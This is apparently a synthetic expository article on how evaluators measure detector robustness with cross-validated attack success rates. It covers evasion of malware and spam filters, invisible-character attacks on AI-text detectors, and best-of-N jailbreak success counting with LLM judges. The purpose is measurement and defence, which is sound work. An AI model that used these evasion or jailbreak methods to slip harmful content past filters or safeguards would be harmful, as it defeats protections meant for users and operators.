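# Cross-validated attack success rates as a measure of detector robustness

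## Detectors, adversarial samples and cross-validation

The cross-validated attack success rate measures how well a detector resists deliberate evasion. A detector is a classifier that gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Security teams use detectors to find malware, phishing pages and network intrusions; newer detectors flag machine-written text or prompts meant to make a chatbot misbehave. An evaluator takes items that the detector should flag, alters them to fool it, and calculates the share that it misses. This share is the attack success rate, which malware researchers mostly call the evasion rate. "Cross-validated" means that the evaluator repeated this several times on different divisions of the same data and averaged the results.

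A cross-validated attack success rate combines two practices that don't fit together easily. Security testing assumes an opponent who reacts to the defence, while ordinary cross-validation, a statistical method, works only if nobody reacts.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold to choose a label. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) represents a trained classifier's score as a continuous function $g(x)$ of the input $x$ and sets the threshold at zero, so a file is labelled legitimate if $g(x) < 0$ and malicious otherwise. Whoever runs the detector can move the threshold.

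Take an invented test with 100 malicious files and 1,000 benign ones, at some fixed threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Both rates fall as the threshold rises, so neither means much without the other. A detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless because its false positive rate is also 100%.

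The receiver operating characteristic curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious input above a randomly chosen benign one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. The AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many malicious inputs get through at the threshold in use.

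*EMBER2024* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files, reports an AUROC of 0.9949 for a baseline malware detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 94.48% of the malicious files, so about one in eighteen gets past it without any modification. A 1% rate is lax for many malware detection tasks, which need a rate below 0.1%, according to *EMBER2024*. Evaluators then need large test sets to tell good detectors apart. In the invented test above, 0.1% of the benign files is a single file, so one unusual file could determine the threshold.

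The limit on false alarms has to be strict because malicious inputs are rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring this rarity when interpreting error rates, known as the base-rate fallacy, as a common mistake. If a company's scanner sees a million benign files and 100 malicious ones, at the rates in the table it raises 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred points to a malicious file. The company would have to raise the threshold, which would make it easier for attackers to keep their samples' scores below it. An attack success rate measured at the old threshold would then no longer describe the detector in use.

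### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. (Tampering with the training data is called poisoning.) The attacker starts with a source sample, which is the original malicious or machine-made item, and alters it so that the detector will not flag it. The altered item is called an adversarial sample. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the demonstration of such samples against spam filters to 2004. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, add that a few careful changes to the wording were enough, and that the spam stayed readable.

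A detector's performance on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its performance under attack. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tests detectors of malicious software packages, the bundles of code that programmers download and reuse. The best detector caught 95.27% of malicious packages at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 24.30% after the packages were obfuscated to disguise their code. *RAID* (2025) finds the same for detectors of AI-generated images. It reports an AUROC under attack of 0.31 and an attack success rate of 61.5% in one entry, and 0.01 and 98.6% in another. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the two classes the wrong way round more often than not.

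Each of these percentages depends on the attacker as well as the detector. Researchers describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge of the detector and their ability to alter the input.

A spammer with ten million messages wants as many as possible to arrive, while a spy may need one particular file to pass. Biggio and Roli call the spammer's attack indiscriminate and the spy's targeted. The attack success rate fits the spammer's goal, since it averages over many items and doesn't show whether any particular one will pass. Biggio and colleagues also point out that a slight adjustment can easily stop a sample that only just crosses the threshold, so a sensible attacker tries to push the score as low as possible.

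Attackers may know everything about a detector or almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the detector, including its learned parameters. Few real attackers have this access, but according to NIST, the main reason to study the case is that it tests a system against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, but knows little or nothing else. An attacker who cannot submit inputs can still train a surrogate detector on similar data, attack it, and hope the attack also works on the real detector. Gray-box attacks cover the many cases in between, such as an attacker who knows what the detector measures but has neither its training data nor its parameters.

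"No knowledge" is rarely literal, though. Biggio and Roli give the example of an attacker who pads a malicious program with code that never runs. The padding has no effect on a detector that analyzes what programs do when they run, so the attacker has to know, or find out, at least what kind of evidence the detector uses.

As for power, the attacker can alter only so much before the item stops being worth sending. Malware must still work and spam must still make sense. Biggio and colleagues, who attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, treat removing content from a PDF as infeasible and note that adding content can shift several of the measured features together. They write the attacker's problem as

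$$x^* = \arg\min_x \hat{g}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the source sample and $\hat{g}$ is the detector's score, or the surrogate's estimate of it. The function $d$ measures how far the altered sample is from the original, for instance by counting changed words, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance allowed. A larger $d_{\max}$ allows every alteration that a smaller one does, and others. The success rate of the best possible attack therefore never falls as $d_{\max}$ grows, and a single success rate describes only one value of $d_{\max}$.

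### Cross-validation, step by step

Testing a detector on the samples used to train it overestimates its performance. Arlot and Celisse, in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), trace that observation to the early 1930s. The obvious remedy is to hold some samples back for testing, but the result then depends on which samples are held back. *Malware Detection Through Memory Analysis* (2026) warns that shuffling the samples differently can change the result substantially.

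In k-fold cross-validation, every sample is used for both training and testing, but never in the same round. Suppose there are 100 samples, 20 malicious and 80 benign, and k is 5. The evaluator shuffles the samples and splits them into five folds of 20. The folds are usually stratified, meaning each has the same mix of classes, here four malicious samples and 16 benign. The evaluator sets fold 1 aside, trains a detector on the 80 samples in folds 2 to 5, and uses it to score fold 1. The evaluator then trains a new detector from scratch on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and uses it to score fold 2. After five rounds there are five fold detectors, and each of the 100 samples has one score, from a detector that was not trained on it.

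Say the fold detectors catch 4, 3, 4, 2 and 3 of their four malicious samples. The true positive rates are 100%, 75%, 100%, 50% and 75%, and the cross-validated rate is their average, 80%. In general the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in \text{fold } j} e_i$$

where $n_j$ is the number of scored samples in fold $j$ and $e_i$ is the result for sample $i$, for example 1 if the detector flagged it and 0 if not. Nothing in the formula cares what $e_i$ records. It can just as well be 1 when an attack succeeds.

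The detector that goes into service is usually trained on all 100 samples, rather than being one of the five fold detectors. The average across the folds may not accurately describe that particular detector. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model in hand.

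The number of folds, k, is usually 5 or 10. *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026), a software-engineering study with a small dataset, gives the standard argument for 10, which is that each sample is used once for testing and nine times for training. With only two or three folds, the training sets become small enough to distort the estimate. Using one sample per fold leaves only that sample in each test set and requires as many training runs as there are samples.

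Cross-validation is attractive when samples are scarce, as they often are in security research. Benign traffic is easy to collect but malicious samples are not, and *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) deliberately reproduces this imbalance before running five stratified folds. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026), which aims to identify the group that wrote a piece of malware, has so few samples for some groups that it bases the number of folds on the data. Where possible, its two-class models use between three and five folds, as many as will leave at least ten positive samples in each. *Memory-Based Malware Detection under Limited Data Conditions* (2026) runs five folds on only 500 samples.

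All three of those studies, however, use cross-validation to choose a model's settings, while *Malware Detection Through Memory Analysis* uses it to evaluate the detector. The term "cross-validation" in a methods section can refer to either use.

### What an adversary does to the assumption

The average over the folds is a reliable forecast only if future data resemble the data already collected. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption, and their framework for testing classifiers under simulated attack starts from the premise that it fails. Cross-validation alone cannot reveal this failure. Shuffling makes every fold a random sample of the same dataset, so the scoring fold will resemble the training folds even if future data differ.

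A detector's inputs can change without any malice, as when programs get new versions or people change how they write. An adversary is a harder case because the attacker picks inputs by how the detector treats them. The inputs the detector will face therefore depend partly on the detector itself, and reshuffling samples collected beforehand cannot produce them.

The history of spam shows why a cross-validated score may not hold up against new attacks. Filters learned to recognise the words common in spam, so spammers misspelled those words and added innocent ones. In 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, spammers moved the message into an attached image, which text filters could not read. When defenders began extracting text from images, spammers added noise to the images. A text filter cross-validated on mail from 2004 could have had an excellent score, but the score would have measured its performance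 only on that year's mail. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which evaluates detectors of attacks involving AI agents, accordingly treats its ordinary five-fold result as a measure of how well a detector fits the collected data, not how well it generalises.

Evaluators can simulate an adversary within cross-validation by altering the malicious samples in each scoring fold before running that fold's detector on them. They then record which samples evade detection and average the results across folds as before. This is an improvement, but the average still describes future attacks only to the extent that future attackers resemble the simulated one.

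Suppose a paper on a new detector reports "attack success rate 12%, 10-fold cross-validation". The phrase does not specify which samples the 12% is a share of, and that choice can change the figure substantially. In a single run against one model, an intrusion-detection experiment in *Extending XReason* (2025) found that the attack fooled the model on 2,821 of 8,853 samples (31.86%), but on 66.84% of the 3,058 samples that the model had originally labelled as attacks. The phrase also leaves out the threshold, what the attacker knew and could change, how the evaluator divided the data, and whether the altered items still did their job. These omissions limit what a reader can conclude about the chance that a real attacker gets through.

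## What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate depends on which samples researchers count as attacked and which they count as successes. Some divide by the number of all malicious samples, others by the number the detector caught before the attack. Some count any altered sample that gets past the detector as a success, while others also require that it still works. The malware literature uses "attack success rate" and "evasion rate" for all of these, so a reader has to check each paper's formula.

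Suppose an evaluator runs a detector on 200 malicious files. It flags 160 and misses 40. The evaluator then attacks the files, and 48 of the 160 now get past the detector. Of those 48, 36 still function and 12 no longer do. The 40 files that the detector missed at the start stay missed. The evaluator can report any of four rates:

| Files counted as successes | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 48 that the detector caught before the attack and misses after it | 160 caught before the attack | 30% |
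| 36 of those 48 that still function | 160 caught before the attack | 22.5% |
| The same 36 | All 200 | 18% |
| All 88 that the detector misses after the attack (48 + 40) | All 200 | 44% |

### Which samples go into the denominator

The 30% rate leaves out the 40 files that needed no attack to get through. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), a study of attacks on Windows malware detectors, writes it as

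$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\,f(z) = 1 \,\wedge\, f(z_{adv}) = 0\,|}{|\,f(z) = 1\,|}$$

where $z$ is the original file, $z_{adv}$ is its altered version, and $f$ is 1 when the detector flags a file and 0 when it doesn't. *PhantomCall* (2026), which attacks detectors that analyze how a program's functions call one another, uses the same definition.

Small differences in the wording of a definition can change the denominator. Kozák and Jureček (2023), in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, divide by the number of files submitted to the detector, after discarding those it missed in their original form. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) also divides by the number of files submitted, but its definition doesn't exclude the files missed in their original form. In the example above, Kozák and Jureček would report 30%. Without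 the exclusion, the rate is 24% (48 of 200) or 44%, depending on whether a file the detector never caught counts as a successful adversarial sample.

Dividing by the number of detected files isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make a poor detector look robust. Suppose a rival detector flags only the 100 most blatant of the same 200 files, and 20 of those evade it after the attack. The attack's success rate is 20%, against 30% for the original detector. But the rival misses 120 of the 200 files (60%) after the attack, while the original misses 44%. The rival's rate is lower because it had already missed the difficult files before the attack, which excludes them from the calculation.

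Anyone with both the miss rate before the attack, $m$, and the success rate among detected files, $a$, can calculate the total miss rate:

$$m + (1 - m)\,a$$

In the example this is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44. The formula assumes that altering a file never causes the detector to catch one it had missed, but this occasionally happens. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes an attack on 34,327 files in which the detector's label for 218 files changed from benign to malicious. In the same experiment, 23,239 of the 25,204 malicious files that the detector had caught evaded it after being altered. The resulting rate of 92.2% covers only those 25,204 files.

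The exclusion also makes it harder to compare detectors tested on the same dataset. Kozák and Jureček ran altered versions of 2,000 malware files through leading antivirus products. Their strongest single attack evaded one product 34.48% of the time and another only 2.15%. Each product misses different unaltered files, so these percentages are based on somewhat different sets of malware. Cross-validation has the same problem, because each fold detector catches a different share of its own fold.

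### Whether the altered item still works

An altered file that gets past the detector but no longer runs is useless to an attacker. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* and *PhantomCall* therefore separately report the semantics preservation rate, the share of successful evasions that keep the original malicious behaviour. In the example, this rate is 36 of 48, or 75%, so 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5% of attempts produce working, undetected malware. Readers who compare only success rates can easily prefer the wrong attack. An attack with a 90% success rate and 20% preservation produces working, undetected malware 18% of the time, while one with a 40% success rate and 95% preservation does so 38% of the time.

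Hu, Ebrahimi and Chen (2021), in *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors*, put the requirement into the rate itself:

$$\text{Evasion rate} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{N}$$

Here $E$ is the set of altered files that evade the detector, $F$ is the set that still function, and $N$ is the number of files that went into the attack. The formula gives 18% in the example if $E$ includes only files that the detector caught before they were altered. The literal definition of $E$ could also include the 40 files that the detector missed before the attack. If those still function, the rate is 76 of 200, or 38%, which is the share of all the attacker's files that evade the detector and still function.

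A later section covers how to establish that a file functions. Text has no natural yes-or-no test of this kind. An evaluator can compute how similar in meaning the altered text is to the original, but someone has to decide how much similarity is enough, and a looser standard produces a higher success rate.

### When the detector guards another model

Some detectors protect a second model. For instance, a filter may screen prompts before they reach a chatbot, or keep images that show signs of tampering from reaching a classifier. To succeed, an attack must then get past the filter and also have its intended effect on the second model. A malicious prompt may pass the filter but achieve nothing because it is too garbled for the chatbot to follow.

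*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) defines three rates for the image case, starting from the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. The classification success rate is the share of these that it mislabels afterwards. Conditional evasion is the share of the mislabelled images that the detector also misses. The joint success rate is the share of all the starting images that are both mislabelled and missed, which is the product of the other two rates. If an attack makes the classifier mislabel 80 of 100 images and the detector misses 10 of those 80, the three rates are 80%, 12.5% and 10%. The paper calls the remaining 90% the robust accuracy of the whole system, since in those cases either the label was right or the detector raised an alarm.

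The joint success rate depends on how often the detector misses the images that fool the classifier, so an evaluator can't calculate it exactly from the overall error rates of the classifier and the detector. In one of their experiments, the classifier mislabelled 74.25% of the attacked images and the detector missed 15.16% of all attacked images. Multiplying these rates gives 11.3%, but the measured joint rate was 9.2%, because the detector did somewhat better on the images that had fooled the classifier than on the attacked images as a whole.

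Counting only the attacks that fool both the classifier and the detector can reverse a ranking of attacks. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, define a success rate under detection, which is the ordinary success rate multiplied by the share of attacked images that a detector misses. They compared AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks used by a well-known robustness ranking, with an older attack called DeepFool. Both fooled an unprotected classifier on every image tested from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With a simple detector in place, AutoAttack's rate fell to 0.33%, while DeepFool's was still 47%. AutoAttack changes images enough for the detector to pick up the changes easily.

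That 47% needs to be read alongside the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Lorenz and colleagues report an F1 score of 52.3% for DeepFool. If the test set held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, these figures imply that the detector flagged about half of the clean images as well as about half of the attacked ones, which is no better than random guessing.

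### One success in several tries

Attackers can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. Research on them usually counts a request as a success if any attempt at it works. The "attack success rate" in these papers is thus the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved, and most individual attempts may have failed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that an attempt that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

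*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison that mixed two papers' rules for counting success. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Their method collected eight responses from the chatbot under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if that response was harmful. The rival method spent 500 steps refining its prompt but collected only one response to the result. A request that draws a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries, so the two success rates don't show which method is better.

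Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition achieves without a jailbreak method. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight chatbot, 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges of success, so the five-point gap is approximate.

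The formula also requires that every sample be equally easy to attack, which is rarely true. Suppose single attempts succeed 20% of the time on average. If every sample has a 20% chance, ten tries succeed on 89% of them. If attacks always succeed on a fifth of the samples and never on the rest, the rate stays at 20% no matter how many tries are made. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they raised a chatbot's randomness. The average single-try rate stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the rate for 49 tries rose because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

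*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation by drawing each request's success probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of requests that survive $N$ tries is then

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

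where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 99$, the average probability is 1% and the expression simplifies to $99/(99+N)$. After 90 tries the success rate is 48%, compared with 60% if every request had a probability of exactly 1%. After 392 tries it is 80% instead of 98%. Plugging the average probability into the simple formula can only overstate the result, never understate it, because the easy requests fall early and the later tries go to the hard ones.

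Malware detectors depart from the formula in another way. Most give the same file the same score every time, so the attacker has to alter the file differently at each try, and usually learns from the detector's previous answer. The attempts are then neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, and the relevant count is the number of queries, meaning files the attacker may submit and get an answer about. Hu and colleagues allow one query. Under that limit, their attack evaded the malware detector MalConv in 24.51% of cases, and an earlier attack, MalRNN, did so in 4.12%. Kozák and Jureček cite an average of 73.24% for MalRNN against the same detector, from the original MalRNN paper, which set no query limit. Other differences between the experiments may account for part of the gap between the two MalRNN results.

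A single reported "attack" can also include extra tries. Kozák and Jureček combine two attacks by running the first on every file and the second only on the first one's failures. Their best combination evaded antivirus products 15.9% of the time on average, 36% more often than one of its component attacks alone and 627% more often than the other. The combined rate cannot be lower than the first attack's, because the second attack doesn't change the first one's successes. The combination also assumes that the attacker can find out, after the first attack, which files the product caught.

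Evaluators must also decide whether the attacker may use a different alteration for each sample. If three alterations each fool the detector on a different third of the samples, each has a success rate of 33%, but an attacker who may pick the right one for each sample succeeds every time. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreak papers have used the label "Top-1" both for the success rate of the best single alteration and for the share of samples on which at least one alteration succeeds.

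Some attackers need reliability more than a single success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a jailbreak as successful only if all $k$ attempts work. For a single request with success probability $p$, the rate is $p^k$. An attack that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten tries, but it is practically certain to succeed under the usual rule, which requires only one success. The usual rule suits an attacker who can fail against a detector without consequences. If one alarm is enough to get the attacker blocked, the single-try rate is more informative.

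### Errors in judging success

Whether a detector flagged a file is a matter of record. Whether the file still works, or whether a chatbot's answer was really harmful, is a judgement, and evaluators often leave it to an automated judge. Such a judge is itself a classifier with error rates of its own. Let $a$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

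$$\text{TPR} \cdot a + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - a)$$

They imagine two systems that attackers defeat equally often, with a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge recognizes 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly accepts 16% of the failed ones, so the formula gives a reported rate of 0.46. On the second, it recognizes 90% and wrongly accepts 30%, so the reported rate is 0.60, because most of its mistakes there inflate the count. A reader would conclude that the first system is considerably safer, when the judge is just more lenient with the second.

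*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers, and concludes that the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. Strictly, the two kinds of error can also cancel out, as they would for the lenient judge above if the true rate were 75%. But the same judge would report 30% for a detector that no attack ever defeated. False acceptances distort the reported rate most when real successes are rare, as they are for any good detector. If the true rate is 2%, a judge that recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly accepts only 5% of failures reports 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

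Evaluators can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing so, which amounts to solving the formula for $a$:

$$a = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both 0.5. The evaluator has to measure the error rates separately for each system and attack by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions, and these estimates add some uncertainty. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this. They cite a case in which changing the judge reversed which chatbot appeared more vulnerable. One attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT.

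Mislabelled source samples can also inflate the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test set. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the provider's rules, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. If a system answers a harmless request, the evaluator still records a successful attack. Similarly, if a benign file is mislabelled as malware, the evaluator records an evasion when the detector correctly lets it through.

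### Choosing the threshold

Every rate so far applies to a particular detector threshold. If the evaluator counts all the malicious samples that the detector misses after the attack, as in the 44% of the first example, the attack success rate is 1 minus the true positive rate on the altered samples. Lowering the threshold therefore gives an equal or lower success rate against the same altered samples, but it also causes more false alarms.

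In Yun and colleagues' experiments, catching more attacks meant rejecting far more clean images. At a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, their detector missed 15.16% of the images altered by one simple attack. At a threshold that rejected half of the clean images, it missed only 0.06%, but the share of clean images that the system both accepted and labelled correctly fell from 88.71% to 48.80%. A stronger attack, which took the detector into account, had a joint success rate of 77–79% when 5% of clean images were rejected and 25–31% when half were.

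The usual remedy is to fix the false positive rate in advance, often at 1%, and report the attack success rate at the threshold that produces it. A further issue is that this threshold is normally set using unaltered benign samples, while the malicious samples are altered.

### Altering the benign samples too

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested the effect of altering both classes, human-written and machine-written text. They ran nine detectors of AI-generated text on 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written documents from RAID, a text collection unrelated to the image benchmark of the same name mentioned earlier. They applied the same eleven alterations to both classes, including paraphrasing, synonym substitution, and the insertion of zero-width characters, which are invisible to readers but change the detector's input. They then repeated the study on a second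 collection, DetectRL.

Each detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores on half the unaltered human documents, so that it flagged 1% of them. The threshold was checked on the other half and kept the same for every alteration. For Binoculars, a detector that compares how two language models score a text, the threshold flagged 6 of the 720 human documents held back for checking and 531 of the 720 machine-written ones. After invisible characters were inserted, the same threshold flagged 886 of the 1,440 human documents, or 62%.

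Some of their results for Binoculars and for a simpler detector, which scores how probable a language model finds the text, are as follows:

| Detector and alteration | AUROC, only machine text altered | AUROC, both altered | Machine text flagged | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, none | 0.85 | 0.85 | 74% | 1% |
| Binoculars, paraphrase | 0.93 | 0.81 | 68% | 14% |
| Binoculars, synonyms | 0.67 | 0.80 | 30% | under 1% |
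| Log-likelihood, none | 0.75 | 0.75 | 21% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood, invisible characters | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |

Paraphrasing the machine text lowered the share that Binoculars detected from 74% to 68%, so the attack success rate rose from 26% to 32%. Binoculars' AUROC also rose, which on its own would suggest that the attack had helped the detector. Paraphrasing lowered the detection rate of all nine detectors but raised the AUROC of five.

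The two measures can move in opposite directions because the AUROC covers every threshold, while the detection rate depends on one. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing makes the scores of machine text more uniform. For example, a detector with a threshold of 10 might score nearly all human documents below 5. Before paraphrasing, 74% of machine documents score 15 and the rest score 0, below most human documents. After paraphrasing, 68% score 11 and the rest score 8. The machine documents now all score above nearly all the human ones, so the AUROC rises to almost 1, but the detection rate falls from 74% to 68%.

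Invisible characters had a larger effect. If an evaluator altered only the machine text, the log-likelihood detector would catch 95% of it, up from 21%, with a nearly perfect AUROC. The attack success rate would be 5%, although the detector missed 79% of machine documents without any attack. But the detector also flagged 98% of human documents with the same alteration. The characters moved human text towards "machine" by 2.3 times the original gap between the classes, and machine text by 1.4 times, which left the two classes with nearly the same scores. On DetectRL, this detector and a closely related one flagged all 1,440 altered human documents. On RAID, the version of Fast-DetectGPT that performed better on ordinary text flagged 99.9% of altered human documents, while the weaker version flagged 2%.

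Shill and Nandi compared 162 pairs of detector and alteration across both collections. Altering only the machine text appeared to raise the AUROC in 39 pairs, and the increase was statistically significant in 31 of those. When they altered the human text as well, none of the 162 pairs showed a statistically significant increase.

Refitting the threshold for each alteration would hide the false alarms. If an evaluator reset the log-likelihood detector's threshold after inserting the invisible characters, so that it again flagged 1% of human documents, the false positive rate would be 1% no matter how the alteration had changed the scores. A deployed detector has a single threshold, which its operator set before seeing the altered text, and at that threshold the false positive rate is 98%. The operator can't switch thresholds without knowing which documents have been altered and how.

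According to Shill and Nandi, the original DetectRL benchmark had this flaw. DetectRL attacked human text but compared it with unaltered machine text, and for each condition it used the evaluation data to choose a new threshold that maximized Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The results therefore measure how well the best threshold for each condition separates the two classes, not how many more people a detector with a fixed threshold would wrongly flag.

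The 98% figure shows that the detector was responding to the invisible characters and not to who wrote the text. It doesn't predict how often honest writers would be falsely accused, since few of them fill their documents with invisible characters. Other alterations behave like ordinary evasion. Synonyms reduced Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% and barely changed its results on human text, so the 70% attack success rate does reflect evasion.

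The result also depends on what the evaluator treats as part of the detector. When Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters before scoring, the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate fell back to 1%, and its detection rate returned to its original, modest level. This cleaning did not undo synonym substitutions. The attack success rate for invisible characters therefore depends mostly on whether the text is cleaned before scoring.

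Even ordinary differences between documents, such as length, can make a fixed threshold unreliable. When Shill and Nandi cut the texts to 50 words, the detector RADAR caught 74% of machine documents instead of 24%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the human texts of that length.

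## Running the folds with an attacker in the loop

Evaluators who count successes the same way can still run the attack differently. They can alter the samples before splitting the data into folds, attack each fold's detector after training it, or attack a different detector altogether. A paper can report any of these results as a "10-fold attack success rate", but each has a different estimand, the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate.

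### The 2014 framework

Biggio and colleagues, in the 2014 paper that rejected the stationarity assumption, give a general recipe for adding an attacker to ordinary resampling:

1. Describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and power.
2. Turn the description into a data model: how common each class is, what share of each class the attacker alters, and what the altered samples look like.
3. Draw k pairs of training and testing sets by cross-validation or a similar method, and change each set to fit the data model.
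4. Train on each training set, test on its partner, and average the k results.

The data model treats each class as a mixture of altered and unaltered samples:

$$p(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y, A{=}1)\,p(A{=}1 \mid y) + p(x \mid y, A{=}0)\,p(A{=}0 \mid y)$$

Here $x$ is a sample, $y$ is its class, and $A$ is 1 if the attacker altered it. Suppose a detector misses 10% of unaltered malware and 60% of altered malware, and attackers alter 30% of the malware they send. The detector will miss 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25% of malware overall. Evasion tests usually assume the harshest mixture, in which the attacker alters every malicious test sample but leaves the legitimate samples and the training data unchanged.

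To build a test set of n samples, the evaluator then follows a short algorithm:

```
S ← empty set
repeat n times:
    draw a class y in the assumed proportions
    draw "altered" or "unaltered" with the assumed probability for y
    draw a sample x at random from the samples of that kind
    add (x, y) to S
return S
```

The same sample can come up more than once. If the attack makes one fixed change to each malicious file, a fold with 20 malicious files yields at most 20 distinct adversarial samples, however large n is.

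The paper's first worked example is a spam filter. Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails of a public collection in chronological order, trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the rest. They compared two linear classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. Both classifiers add up the weights of the words present in an email. The simulated spammer knows the weights and may change a limited number of words per email. The best attack changes the words with the largest weights first, inserting those that suggest legitimate mail and disguising those that suggest spam, until it reaches the limit.

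The eight filters did about equally well without an attack. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every allowance. A designer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to choose it. Still, changing 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, was enough to get all the spam through.

The spam example has only one training set and one testing set, so k is 1. The paper's other two examples, on biometric login and network intrusion, also use a single split. The spam example does use five-fold cross-validation, but only to tune a setting of the SVM, with no attacker involved.

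Five folds produce five filters with different weights. The spammer's changes depend on those weights, so an email altered to fool one filter may not fool another. The evaluator therefore has to choose which detector the attacker works against, a choice that is easy to miss with a single split. Different choices lead to four protocols.

### A fixed pool of adversarial samples

The simplest protocol treats adversarial samples as ordinary data:

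```
make the adversarial samples once
mix them with the other data and divide everything into k folds
for j = 1 to k:
    train detector f_j on every fold except j
    r_j ← share of the adversarial samples in fold j that f_j misses
report the average of r_1, ..., r_k
```

Each fold detector trains on adversarial samples from the other folds. The average success rate across folds therefore estimates how often a detector trained on samples from an attack misses new samples from the same attack. This is useful if attackers keep using a familiar tool. It tells us little about attackers who adapt to the detector, because no attack is run against the fold detectors themselves.

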